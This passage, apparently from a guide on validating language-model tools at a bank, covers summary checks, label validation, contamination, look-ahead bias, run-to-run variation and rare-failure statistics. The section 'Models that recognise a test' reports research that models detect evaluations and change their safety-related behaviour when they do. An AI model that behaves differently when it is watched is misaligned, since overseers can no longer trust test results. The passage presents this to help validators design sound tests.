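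The hallucination review looks for invented content. One method uses a language model to judge whether the transcript contradicts each statement in the summary. Another generates several summaries and looks for statements that appear in only some of them. A third turns the summary's main facts into questions, has a language model answer them separately and compares the answers. The paper insists that people check a sample, because these automated scores contain errors. The toxicity review uses specialised models to find offensive language.

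Summary C shows how uneven the coverage is. It contains nothing false or offensive, and the summariser might still omit the fee if the input had a few misspellings. Only the reviews of performance and weaknesses could catch the omission, and both depend on somebody knowing the key points of the call. A summary could even do better in the toxicity review by leaving out something it should mention, such as a customer's complaint that an employee used a racial slur.

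### Validating labels without a benchmark

Hansen tries to validate labels, such as "positive", "neutral" or "negative" for a piece of financial news, without any human answers. A language model labels a passage, then writes new passages from the label. The label counts as valid if the new passages resemble the original closely enough.

To measure resemblance, software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, and is 1 when they are the same. If y is the original passage and ŷ₁ to ŷ_N are the new ones, the test statistic is the average similarity:

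τ = (1/N) × [cos(y, ŷ₁) + … + cos(y, ŷ_N)]

To find out what value of τ to expect, Hansen replaces the original with a passage that the language model wrote from the same label, and repeats this many times. The label fails if τ is lower than 95% of these simulated values.

The method risks circularity because the language model checks its own work, so Hansen adds two preliminary tests. First, when the language model writes a passage from a label and then labels that passage, it should recover the original label. Second, passages written from different labels should be clearly different. A system that writes cheerful text whatever the label would fail the second test. The method can still miss errors that cancel out exactly, such as when the language model swaps "positive" and "negative" when both reading and writing. Hansen considers this highly unlikely.

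Hansen used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to test six labelling tasks on five passages, including a bank's annual filing and a Reddit comment. According to the paper's overview, 21 of the 30 labels passed. Simple sentiment passed every time, but clarity failed for three of the five passages. On a five-point scale, the label "mostly negative" failed for both passages that received it, because the language model gave that label to the "mostly negative" texts it had written itself only 5% to 7% of the time. The method also caught the language model clearly mislabelling the filing as discussing investments, with a similarity of 0.545, below the threshold of 0.590.

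A larger trial used news sentences that between five and eight people had already labelled. Where all of them had agreed, 82% of the language model's labels passed Hansen's test and 92% matched the human label. Where only 50% to 66% had agreed, the figures were 68% and 65%. In all 36 cases where the model and the people differed, the people had chosen "neutral". For example, the model labelled a sentence reporting restructuring costs of about €30 million as negative. Hansen suggests that the model had detected an economic meaning the people missed. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because the same model chose the label and wrote the texts for comparison.

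The 82% is also a pass rate, not the share of labels that are correct. The test treats a label as valid unless there is strong evidence against it, so a weak test would pass many wrong labels. Some margins were tiny. For example, the filing's "negative" label passed with 0.623 against 0.620. But Hansen found the test rather strict in practice, since it rejected some sensible labels and every label that passed looked appropriate.

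The bank could use this method alongside human checks for the "low", "medium" or "high" risk label. It is much less suitable for the summaries, because it needs a fixed list of labels to compare and a summary has none. A new call written from summary C would be about a blocked card and might well be similar to the original overall, even without the $35 fee.

### Where open-endedness begins

Banks already validate many text systems that have correct answers. A rule that sends every call containing the word "fraud" to the fraud team either works or doesn't. Software that extracts the disputed amount from a call should return $35 if the customer disputed $35. The bank can compare 500 extracted amounts with the amounts people heard in the recordings and report an error rate, which is close to ordinary outcomes analysis.

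The bank should check output against a correct value wherever one exists. The format of the output doesn't reliably show where that is, although Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw the line between bounded output, such as classification and extraction, and newly generated text. An amount such as "$35" has a correct value even in a free-text summary, while the choice of "high" from a list of three options may be debatable. According to *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a task can lack a single correct response because the instruction gives too little context or contains a poorly defined concept.

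A question is therefore open-ended when competent people with the same recording and instructions could defend different answers. On the invented call, the amount and the deadline each have one correct answer. "I'll call you by Friday" is clearly a promise, but whether "I'll see what I can do" is one is debatable. Whether to mention the blocked card is open-ended, and so is the choice between "fee" and "charge", though that choice hardly matters.

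The bank can move this line by defining its terms. If it defines a promise as a statement in which the agent names a specific action, "I'll see what I can do" no longer counts, and two employees should usually list the same promises. With enough definitions, much of the summary becomes a form with fields for disputed charges, requests, promises and deadlines, and a validator can calculate an error rate for each field. The bank might then reasonably ask whether it needs free text at all.

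People write definitions with familiar calls in mind, so the definitions can miss important details in other calls. Suppose a customer mentions that she couldn't buy her medication because of the fee. A good summary would include this, but the form has no field for it, so the summariser could leave it out and still score 100%.

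## Back-testing on data the model may have seen

One part of the application's output, the "low", "medium" or "high" risk label, can be checked against a real outcome, because the customer either goes to a regulator or doesn't. To save time, a validator might run the application on complaints from 2023, whose outcomes the bank already has. The scorecard's out-of-time test works the same way. That test is fair because events in 2023 could not have influenced coefficients fitted to earlier loans.

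With a language model, that separation may not exist. Suppose many customers complained in 2023 about the same insurance fee, and a regulator fined several banks over it in 2024. If the vendor trained the model on news from 2024, the application may well label those complaints "high", although no employee would have done so in 2023. The back-test would look excellent but be a poor guide to how the application handles the next such fee.

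### Three faults

Three different faults can make a result on old data too good:

- Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.
- Look-ahead bias arises when a model "predicts" an event that its training data already described. The test itself may never have left the bank.
- Repeated tuning means changing an application until it does well on one particular test. The training data may be perfectly clean, because the developers themselves carry information from the test into the design.

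SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, is a clear case of contamination. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it.

Even partial exposure can change which model looks better. Suppose a language model has seen 100 of 500 test questions and answers all of those correctly, but gets 70% of the other 400 right. It scores 76% overall, while a second model that has seen none of the questions scores 74%, even though the second model would do better on new questions.

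Even if the vendor allowed a search of the training data for exact copies, finding none would not rule out contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that paraphrases, translations and online discussions of the questions can also contaminate a test.

Repeated tuning, like that of the team that tried 200 prompts, is easier for a bank to detect because the bank can test the application on new calls. Vendors are also tempted to tune to the test, on a larger scale. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that organising development around public scores makes it harder to distinguish improving a model from improving its test results.

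### Recall of past outcomes

The best-known experiments on look-ahead bias are in *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025). The paper tested a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, giving it the name of an economic statistic and a date and asking for the value. Its unemployment rates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months between January 1990 and September 2023, and by 0.26 points for the 17 months from October 2023. Seventeen months is a small sample, but nobody could guess the earlier rates that accurately from the dates alone.

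Given a day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal, the model also named the correct month and year 90.4% of the time for dates before the cutoff and 20.7% of the time for dates after it.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has seen the outcomes, we cannot infer from its forecasts what it would have predicted otherwise. A correct forecast could be due to skill or recall, and a wrong one is no more informative, because the model may be imitating what a forecaster would have written at the time.

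Telling the model to ignore later information does not solve the problem. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in 51 later quarters. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, the model answered for 50 quarters and correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of them. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 quarters and was right in 69% of the rest. The later figures were still in the model despite the refusals and lower accuracy.

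They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. The answer would not change for the disputed $35, so old calls are a fair test of whether the summariser copies amounts correctly. It would change for the risk label. Summaries fall in between, because choosing what to include means judging what is important. The summariser might give the insurance fee more prominence when summarising a 2023 call than it would have without the later news.

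### Newer tests for look-ahead bias

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured recall separately for each forecast. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, allowing the answer "unknown". Their measure of recall was the sum of the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down". In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose about 318% the day after the company announced a government loan. Given only the company and the date, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

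Averaged over companies, this recall measure was well above zero for the years in the training data and fell almost to zero in the year after the cutoff. Gao and colleagues then had the model judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company. Before the cutoff, a one-step improvement in its judgement predicted a 0.21% higher return the next day. The effect was about a third larger where the recall measure was one standard deviation higher, and this difference disappeared after the cutoff. The test takes little compute, but a bank can run it only if the vendor provides token probabilities.

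It also measures whether the model commits to an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is right. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures. The paper scored accuracy only where repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer, and corrected for the Federal Reserve's tendency to leave rates unchanged. With these adjustments, guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 scored 76%, but it chose an option containing "I know this value" for only 38% of the facts.

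Qian and colleagues also simulated a back-test by telling each model to answer as of the end of the previous month. For dates within its knowledge period, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Its accuracy for later dates was 39%. A validator who saw only the 82% figure would expect the system to be right about twice as often as it would be in use.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a set of economic figures and asked for an interest-rate forecast, then repeated the request with the same figures and a date long after the model's release. A model using only the figures, as instructed, should give the same forecast both times. None of the models they tested passed. Eliseev and Seleznev also point out a subtler bias. A model may do better on past periods even without recalling the outcome, because it has absorbed speeches,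 policy debates and other background from those years that it will lack for next year.

Recall does not necessarily improve a forecast, however. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) compared ordinary language models with date-limited ones, which are trained only on text from before a given date. They asked each model whether US growth had been above 2% in a given quarter. They then measured the probability that a model scored a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. Models that could not have seen the outcomes still reached up to 0.64, because their answers happened to line up with good and bad eras. Six of seven ordinary models beat a date-limited model on the same questions. But when the models used Federal Reserve documents to help forecast growth, having seen the outcomes gave no detectable benefit. The data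 could reliably reveal only improvements of roughly 9% or more, so a smaller benefit may exist.

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time. These forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date, although simulated forecasts for past periods had been about as good as standard benchmarks.

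### What the remedies cost

The cleanest remedy is to test on events after the training cutoff. This is easy for summaries, since the bank records 50,000 new calls a month. Testing the risk label takes longer because the bank has to wait for complaints to reach a regulator. Suppose the label was right for 80% of several thousand old complaints, but its true accuracy on new ones is only 70%. With 50 new complaints, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the validator could easily miss the difference. With 500, it is about 2 points, which is small enough to detect the drop. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to using a small recent sample as a quick check on a large old one.

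The stated cutoff date is also an inexact guide to what a model knows. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. Relying on the stated date would have been safe but would have excluded ten quarters of usable data. DeepSeek-V3.2's vendor had published no cutoff. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where a model's knowledge ends, using facts close to the task, and measuring again after each update.

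A model update can invalidate the test. If the bank tests on complaints from early 2026 and the vendor then switches to a language model trained on text up to September, the new training data may include the outcomes. The bank can avoid this by recording predictions before the outcomes exist, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with official statistics. Later updates can't contaminate those results, but the results apply only to the version that made the predictions.

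Private test sets protect mainly against contamination. The bank's recordings have never been on the internet, so the bank is much better protected than someone who relies on public benchmarks. The main drawback is again the time employees must spend. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests may reach training data indirectly, for instance when a developer trains one model on another's output. If the vendor keeps the calls that the bank submits and trains on them, the test may be in the next update's training data. The bank should rule this out in the contract. A private test also does not prevent look-ahead bias if the outcomes were in the news.

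Masking replaces names, dates and sometimes numbers with placeholders so that the model cannot tell which event the text describes. It only partly works. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked transcripts of company earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to name the company. It named the company for every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, about 66% of calls by large companies and 31% by small ones. It did much worse on single headlines, where it was right 7.5% of the time for the largest companies, barely better than always naming the company with the most headlines.

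Masking also removes useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models predict from earnings calls whether a company's credit rating would fall within a year. The original transcripts gave better predictions than the masked ones, even for calls after the cutoff, whose outcomes the models could not recall. In their example, laying off 10,000 people may be a bad sign at a failing retailer but a good one at a profitable technology company. They found little evidence of look-ahead bias in the earlier calls either, so in their case masking mostly did harm. It would do more harm to complaint calls, because it hides details the summary should contain, such as "$35" and "Friday". A newer language model may also identify masked companies that the old one could not, so the validator would have to repeat the identification test after an update.

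Date-limited models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, avoid look-ahead bias by design. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve of them, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained with about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The study measured the bias directly by comparing two ways of judging the same 61,000 news headlines. When each year's headlines were judged by the model with the previous year's cutoff, a one-standard-deviation better judgement predicted a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the latest model judged all the headlines, the increase was 0.330 percentage points, about a sixth more.

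Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are less capable than ordinary ones. The models of Yan and colleagues have 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, they scored 23% to 24%, no better than guessing, like most other models of their size. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with 4 billion parameters that approach the common-sense reasoning and comprehension of ordinary models such as Gemma-3-4B. Even these are far less capable than the models a bank would buy to summarise calls. Later text can also get into the training data if documents carry the wrong date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked for this by asking models to name the winners of elections held after their cutoff dates.

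A more basic problem is that the bank would be testing a different system from the one it uses. A date-limited model can serve as a baseline, as it did for Arunkumar and colleagues, but its results cannot validate the vendor's model. The vendor cannot change a baseline that the bank has stored, but the bank would have to repeat the comparison every time the vendor updated its model.

I would use new calls for nearly every test. Old complaints are still useful for testing facts in the transcript and for finding errors, since a system that fails even when the answers were in its training data has a real problem.

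### Models that recognise a test

Even a test on new, private data assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. Language models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest in its family. *EvalDetectBench* reports that Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts over several steps.

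Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the models' answers about real-use transcripts depended on which model had written the transcript, so part of their apparent skill at recognising tests may be sensitivity to writing style. Many of the tests were also short exam-style questions, which are easy to recognise. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or behave differently when it does.

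System cards, the reports that laboratories publish about their models, provide some evidence of both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that written remarks about being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. These remarks give only a minimum for how often the model recognises tests, since it may do so without writing it down. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026, in which Anthropic and other researchers altered internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

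A bank should therefore be cautious about a vendor's pre-release results, especially on honesty or harmful behaviour. The direction of the error is unclear, because a model may behave better when it is being tested, or worse because a simulated action has no consequences. A low rate of bad behaviour before release is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the same rate observed in ordinary use, and running more tests that the model can recognise as tests would not help much.

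The risk is probably smaller for the summariser. None of this evidence shows that language models write more complete summaries when they recognise a test, and a recorded call gives the model the same input whether or not a validator later checks the summary. Calls invented by a validator are easier to recognise as tests. If the summariser misses a promise in 2% of 500 invented calls before launch and 4% of 500 real calls afterwards, it may have recognised the invented ones. The gap could also be due to chance, since it is a little under two standard errors, or to real callers mumbling, interrupting and changing their minds.

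## Measuring variation and rare failures

A test result for the summariser can change for three reasons even if nobody has changed the application. The validator may run the same call again and get a different summary, because the software samples each token. Somebody may word the request differently, for example "note all commitments" instead of "list any promises". Or the validator may draw a different sample of 500 calls that happens to be harder to summarise.

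Summarising each call only once can't distinguish calls that always cause errors from errors that occur at random. Suppose 20 of 500 summaries omit a promise. The summariser may fail on those 20 calls every time, or it may have a 4% chance of failing on any call. In the first case, the validator can look for what the 20 calls have in common. In the second, there is nothing special about them, and another run would produce omissions in a mostly different set of calls. Summarising each call five times would show which case applies.

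The validator also has to decide what the result should apply to. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs are enough to measure accuracy on the test questions precisely. The estimate for the wider population has a larger margin of error because it also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. A bank nearly always needs the population estimate, since next month's calls will be new ones.

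Two tests with the same average score can differ in how their results vary. NIST reports that a group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Compared with the argument test, results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem but more from one problem to the next.

### Variation at temperature zero

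A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and every run should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

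The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger. The bank's summary can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

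These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal probabilities, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Thinking Machines then used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate set of requests. A bank that runs a downloaded language model could do the same, but it would also have to keep its hardware, software and numerical precision fixed. Yuan et al. (2025) studied the effects of all three in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A bank that buys access over the internet depends on the vendor to make these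 changes.

Identical output can also hide uncertainty (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). If "refund" has a probability of 51% and "callback" 49%, a system at temperature zero will write "refund" nearly every time, and the validator won't see that the two were almost equally likely. Repeated runs at a higher temperature can reveal such cases, but the error rate in the validation report should come from the temperature the bank uses.

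If the bank cannot reproduce the text exactly, it can still make the scoring reproducible by keeping all 500 summaries with their transcripts. A second validator who applies the same rules to them should find the same 20 omissions. A fresh test only has to agree within sampling error. If the second validator draws another 500 calls and finds 27 omissions, the test still replicates the first result, because chance alone would often produce a gap of seven.

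### Response distributions

A response distribution describes how often each kind of answer appears when the same request is run many times. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose it as a basis for validation. They work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, and their method needs only the system's responses:

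1. Fix the task, the language model, the prompt and the settings.
2. Run the request many times, with a new session for each run so that no run can affect the next.
3. Map each response to a category, so that different wordings of the same answer count together.
4. Calculate the share of responses in each category.
5. Change one thing about the request and repeat the runs.
6. Measure the distance between the two distributions.

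For the last step they use, among other measures, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the k categories before the change, and q₁ to qₖ are the shares after it. Suppose summaries of one call state a promised refund in 90% of runs, omit it in 6% and describe it as unconfirmed in 4%. After a change to the prompt, the shares are 78%, 15% and 7%. The distance is half of 12 + 9 + 3 percentage points, or 0.12, which means 12% of the responses have moved to a different category. The distance is 0 if the shares are unchanged and 1 if the two sets of responses have no category in common.

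The distance does not show whether the change was an improvement. If the agent did promise a refund, the new prompt is worse, but the distance would still be 0.12 if the figures were swapped.

### The borrower and the albums

Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried the method on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model from Google. In one task, a borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The rules in the prompt classified borrowers as medium risk if their payments were between 30% and 50% of income. This borrower's payments are 40%, so the correct answer is "medium". They worded the question in five ways and asked each version 100 times at three temperatures.

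The answers depended strongly on the wording, even though the facts and rules stayed the same. The observed error was "high". Asking the model to review the ratio before answering did not fix the problem, and some added instructions made the results worse.

One prompt told the model to give the classification first and an explanation on the next line. In some runs, the model began with "High risk", calculated the ratio as 40%, and then corrected its answer to medium. These responses are wrong if the validator counts only the first classification, but if the final one counts, the model answered this prompt correctly in every run. The error rate therefore depends on how the validator maps text to a category as well as on the language model.

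The right mapping depends on how the bank uses the answer. A loan officer who reads to the end will see the correction, but software that copies the first line into a database will record "high", and the borrower may be refused a loan or charged more. The validator should map each response the way the next person or program in the process will read it, and check a sample of the mapping by hand. Garcia-Lorite and Merino did all their mapping by hand, which would be slow for thousands of summaries.

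Their second task had no correct answer. They asked the model for the best music album ever, requesting only the names of the band and album, and ran each version 50 times. At the lowest temperature, 0.8, 90% of the answers were Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* and 10% were the Beatles' *Abbey Road*. When they told the model that the user was American, *Abbey Road* rose to 64% and *The Dark Side of the Moon* fell to 36%, a distance of 0.54. At the two higher temperatures, the distances were 0.36 and 0.40.

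The form of the question also affected the answers. When the model could give a full answer, it usually ranked *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* first and *The Dark Side of the Moon* about third or fourth. A validator who asks for one-word answers because they are easier to count may therefore be measuring something different from what staff will see. The model named several albums when a separate message described the user as Nigerian, but only one album across 300 runs when that information was in the same prompt as the question. The bank should therefore test the summariser with the transcript, product terms and instructions arranged exactly as in normal use.

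These are small experiments on a single model, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino do not claim the results apply to other models. The shift for American users, at nearly seven standard errors, is far too large to be due to chance. For Spanish users at the same temperature, the distance was 0.10, or about 1.4 standard errors, which may be due to chance. Two sets of 50 runs from the same 90–10 distribution would differ by about 0.05 on average. Rare answers are even harder to measure. In one version of the question, the number of different albums rose from 7 in 50 runs to 11 in 300.

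Some shifts in output are acceptable. For example, it may be reasonable to recommend different music to different people. But if the bank changes only the customer's stated nationality in a call transcript, the promises in the summary should stay the same.

### Testing a change for significance

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that does not need categories. It runs the original and changed requests the same number of times and measures how close the responses are in meaning, using cosine similarity as Hansen does. It then compares the similarities among the original responses with those between the original and changed responses. If the change had no effect, the two sets of similarities should be much alike.

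A permutation test shows how large a difference chance could produce. Software pools all the responses, splits them at random into two equal groups and measures the difference between the groups, repeating this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the original one, the p-value is about 0.01. The test requires no further runs of the language model, which are usually the main expense.

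One experiment compared responses to medical questions with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". GPT-4's responses changed significantly for "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (someone who reviews papers for a machine learning conference), but not for "child", "robot from the future" or any of the four medical roles. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, showed the opposite of what one would want, because three of the medical roles changed its responses significantly and none of the other roles did. With 72 such comparisons in total and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results.

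The more changes a bank tests, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. With 20 harmless rewordings and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. The usual correction, which Rauba and colleagues also suggest, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. This would lower the threshold for each rewording to 0.25%, so the bank would need more runs to detect a real effect.

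Their most useful idea for a bank is to test two kinds of change together. In invented patient records, they changed details that should not affect the medical advice, such as a name, and details that should, such as cholesterol. A good system responds only to the second kind. For the summariser, the validator could change the customer's name in one version of a transcript and change "I'll refund that" to "I can't refund that" in another. The second change would catch a system that never changed its summary, which the first would miss.

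The method depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Two summaries that differ only in whether they use "promised" or "refused" share a topic and nearly all their words, so the software may treat them as almost the same. Rauba and colleagues state that a p-value above the threshold means only that the test detected no shift in meaning by the chosen measure, and they found that p-values varied with the software used to represent the texts. The test can also flag differences that don't matter, because with enough runs even a trivial change in tone becomes statistically significant.

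Sorting responses into categories takes more work than running the permutation test, but it shows the validator what changed. It makes sense to screen many rewordings with the test, and then categorize the responses to the rewordings that seem to matter.

### Consistency on easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined repeated runs with small changes to the question. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and ran each question six times on 18 language models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter measure, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a group four times.

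Some of this fall follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because errors tended to recur on the same questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got wrong in only some runs.

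A model that failed one question usually answered the similar ones correctly. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. So a validator who sees the summariser handle one version of a call correctly has only weak evidence that it will handle a slightly different version correctly. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although people had checked that it was clear. A bank that uses a second language model to check the first should not assume that their errors are independent.

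The 86% figure does not apply to complaint calls. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, but nobody tested whether they would give the same answers twice. The bank also summarises each call only once, so the expected number of bad summaries in a month depends on the single-run error rate. Consistency matters to the bank mainly because customers with nearly identical complaints should get the same treatment, and because one successful run is weak evidence that a known error has gone away.

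### Dividing up the runs

A validator who can afford 5,000 runs could use them on 5,000 calls, or on 500 calls with ten runs each, or on several wordings of the prompt. The best choice depends on where most of the variation comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variation between questions from variation between runs, and Messing adds the wording of the prompt and several other sources. Leaving out the ways in which these interact, the variance of an average score is roughly:

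variance ≈ W/V + C/N + S/M

W, C and S are the variances due to wordings, calls and repeated runs. V is the number of wordings, N the number of calls and M the total number of runs.

Suppose 4% of summaries omit a promise, with C = 0.03 and S = 0.0084, and the rate typically differs by one percentage point between reasonable wordings of the prompt, so W = 0.0001. With one wording and 500 calls, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. With 5,000 calls it is still 1.0, because more calls don't reduce the variation between wordings. A validator who ignored that variation would report 0.3 for the same 5,000 calls. Dividing 500 calls among five wordings gives a standard error slightly below 1.0 with a tenth as many calls.

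A bank that never changes its prompt needs to know only how that prompt performs, so it can leave wording out of the formula. It should include wording if developers edit the prompt every few weeks or if staff type their own requests into a chatbot.

The effect of wording, formatting and choice of grader varies so much between tasks that a bank has to measure it. On a standard multiple-choice test, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Running every question three times was wasteful there, producing errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on a small pilot study. But Messing also cites earlier work in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. In a safety test, the choice of automated grader was the largest source of variance.

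Wang's recommendation to average over repeated runs is consistent with Messing's results because Wang compares two models on the same questions. A hard question is usually hard for both models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out and the variation between runs matters relatively more. On a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an ordinary comparison could detect was about 11 percentage points. Using the same problems for both models and averaging over repeated runs reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

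The bank should use as many different calls as possible to estimate an error rate. When the vendor updates the language model, the validator should run the old and new versions several times each on the same calls.

### No failures in 1,000 calls

Suppose a validator checks 1,000 summaries and finds no omitted promises. If the true omission rate is p and the summaries are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3%. At any higher rate, the validator would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no omissions. For large samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of summaries.

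At the 0.3% limit, 50,000 calls a month would produce 150 bad summaries. To lower the limit to five a month, the validator would need about 30,000 calls without a failure. At 30 minutes a call, people would spend 15,000 hours listening. A single failure in the original 1,000 calls would raise the limit to about 0.47%, or roughly 240 bad summaries a month.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every omission. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.4%. The calculation also assumes that the sampled calls represent those the bank will receive. A thousand calls from January, for example, provide no evidence about omissions in calls about a product launched in June.

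Validators can easily overlook whether test cases are independent. Running ten calls 100 times each produces 1,000 summaries but covers only ten calls. Clustering also occurs, less severely, when a test includes several calls from the same customer, many calls handled by the same agent, or four reworded versions of each call. A common approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster.

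Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within their groups of four questions for the 12 best models. If four versions of each of 250 calls were similarly correlated, the 1,000 cases would give as much information as about 625 to 790 independent ones. The upper limit would rise to between 0.38% and 0.48%, or 190 to 240 summaries a month. With 100 agents, ten calls per agent and a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be about 285 summaries a month.

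A validator who has found no failures cannot estimate this correlation from the test, because every result is the same. The validator must either estimate it from similar tests that did produce failures or avoid the problem by drawing calls at random from many agents, products and weeks.

### Failures that cost more

Some bad summaries do more harm than others. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest giving each category of response a cost and calculating the expected loss, which is the sum of each category's probability times its cost. If 1% of summaries omit a $40 refund, the expected loss is $0.40 per summary. Suppose one summary in 10,000 also omits a customer's report that a stranger is taking money from the account, so nobody blocks the account and the loss averages $20,000. This rarer failure adds $2.00 per summary, which is most of the $2.40 total.

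They use the same calculation to judge controls. A new line in the prompt that halves the number of missed refunds would greatly reduce the error rate but lower the expected loss by only $0.20.

A sample of 1,000 random calls would contain none of the expensive failures about 90% of the time, and the validator would then estimate the loss at around $0.40. If the validator instead used the upper limit of 0.3% for the failure rate, the estimate would be 150 failures a month at $20,000 each, or $3 million. Neither figure helps much in deciding whether to use the summariser.

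Testing the dangerous calls separately is better. Suppose 500 of the month's 50,000 calls include a report of stolen money. One failure per 10,000 summaries is five a month, or 1% of these 500 calls. A random sample of 1,000 calls would include only about ten of them. A validator who instead collects 300 such calls has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure at that rate. If there are none, the upper limit is about 1% of the 500 calls, or five failures a month, and the bank should expect to lose at most about $100,000.

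This works only if the validator can find the right calls. Searching transcripts for "fraud" would miss a customer who says "there's a payment here I don't recognise". Someone also has to decide which failures are expensive before seeing them. For some failures, such as ignoring a customer in distress, estimating the cost is mostly a matter of judgment.

### Forecasting rarer failures

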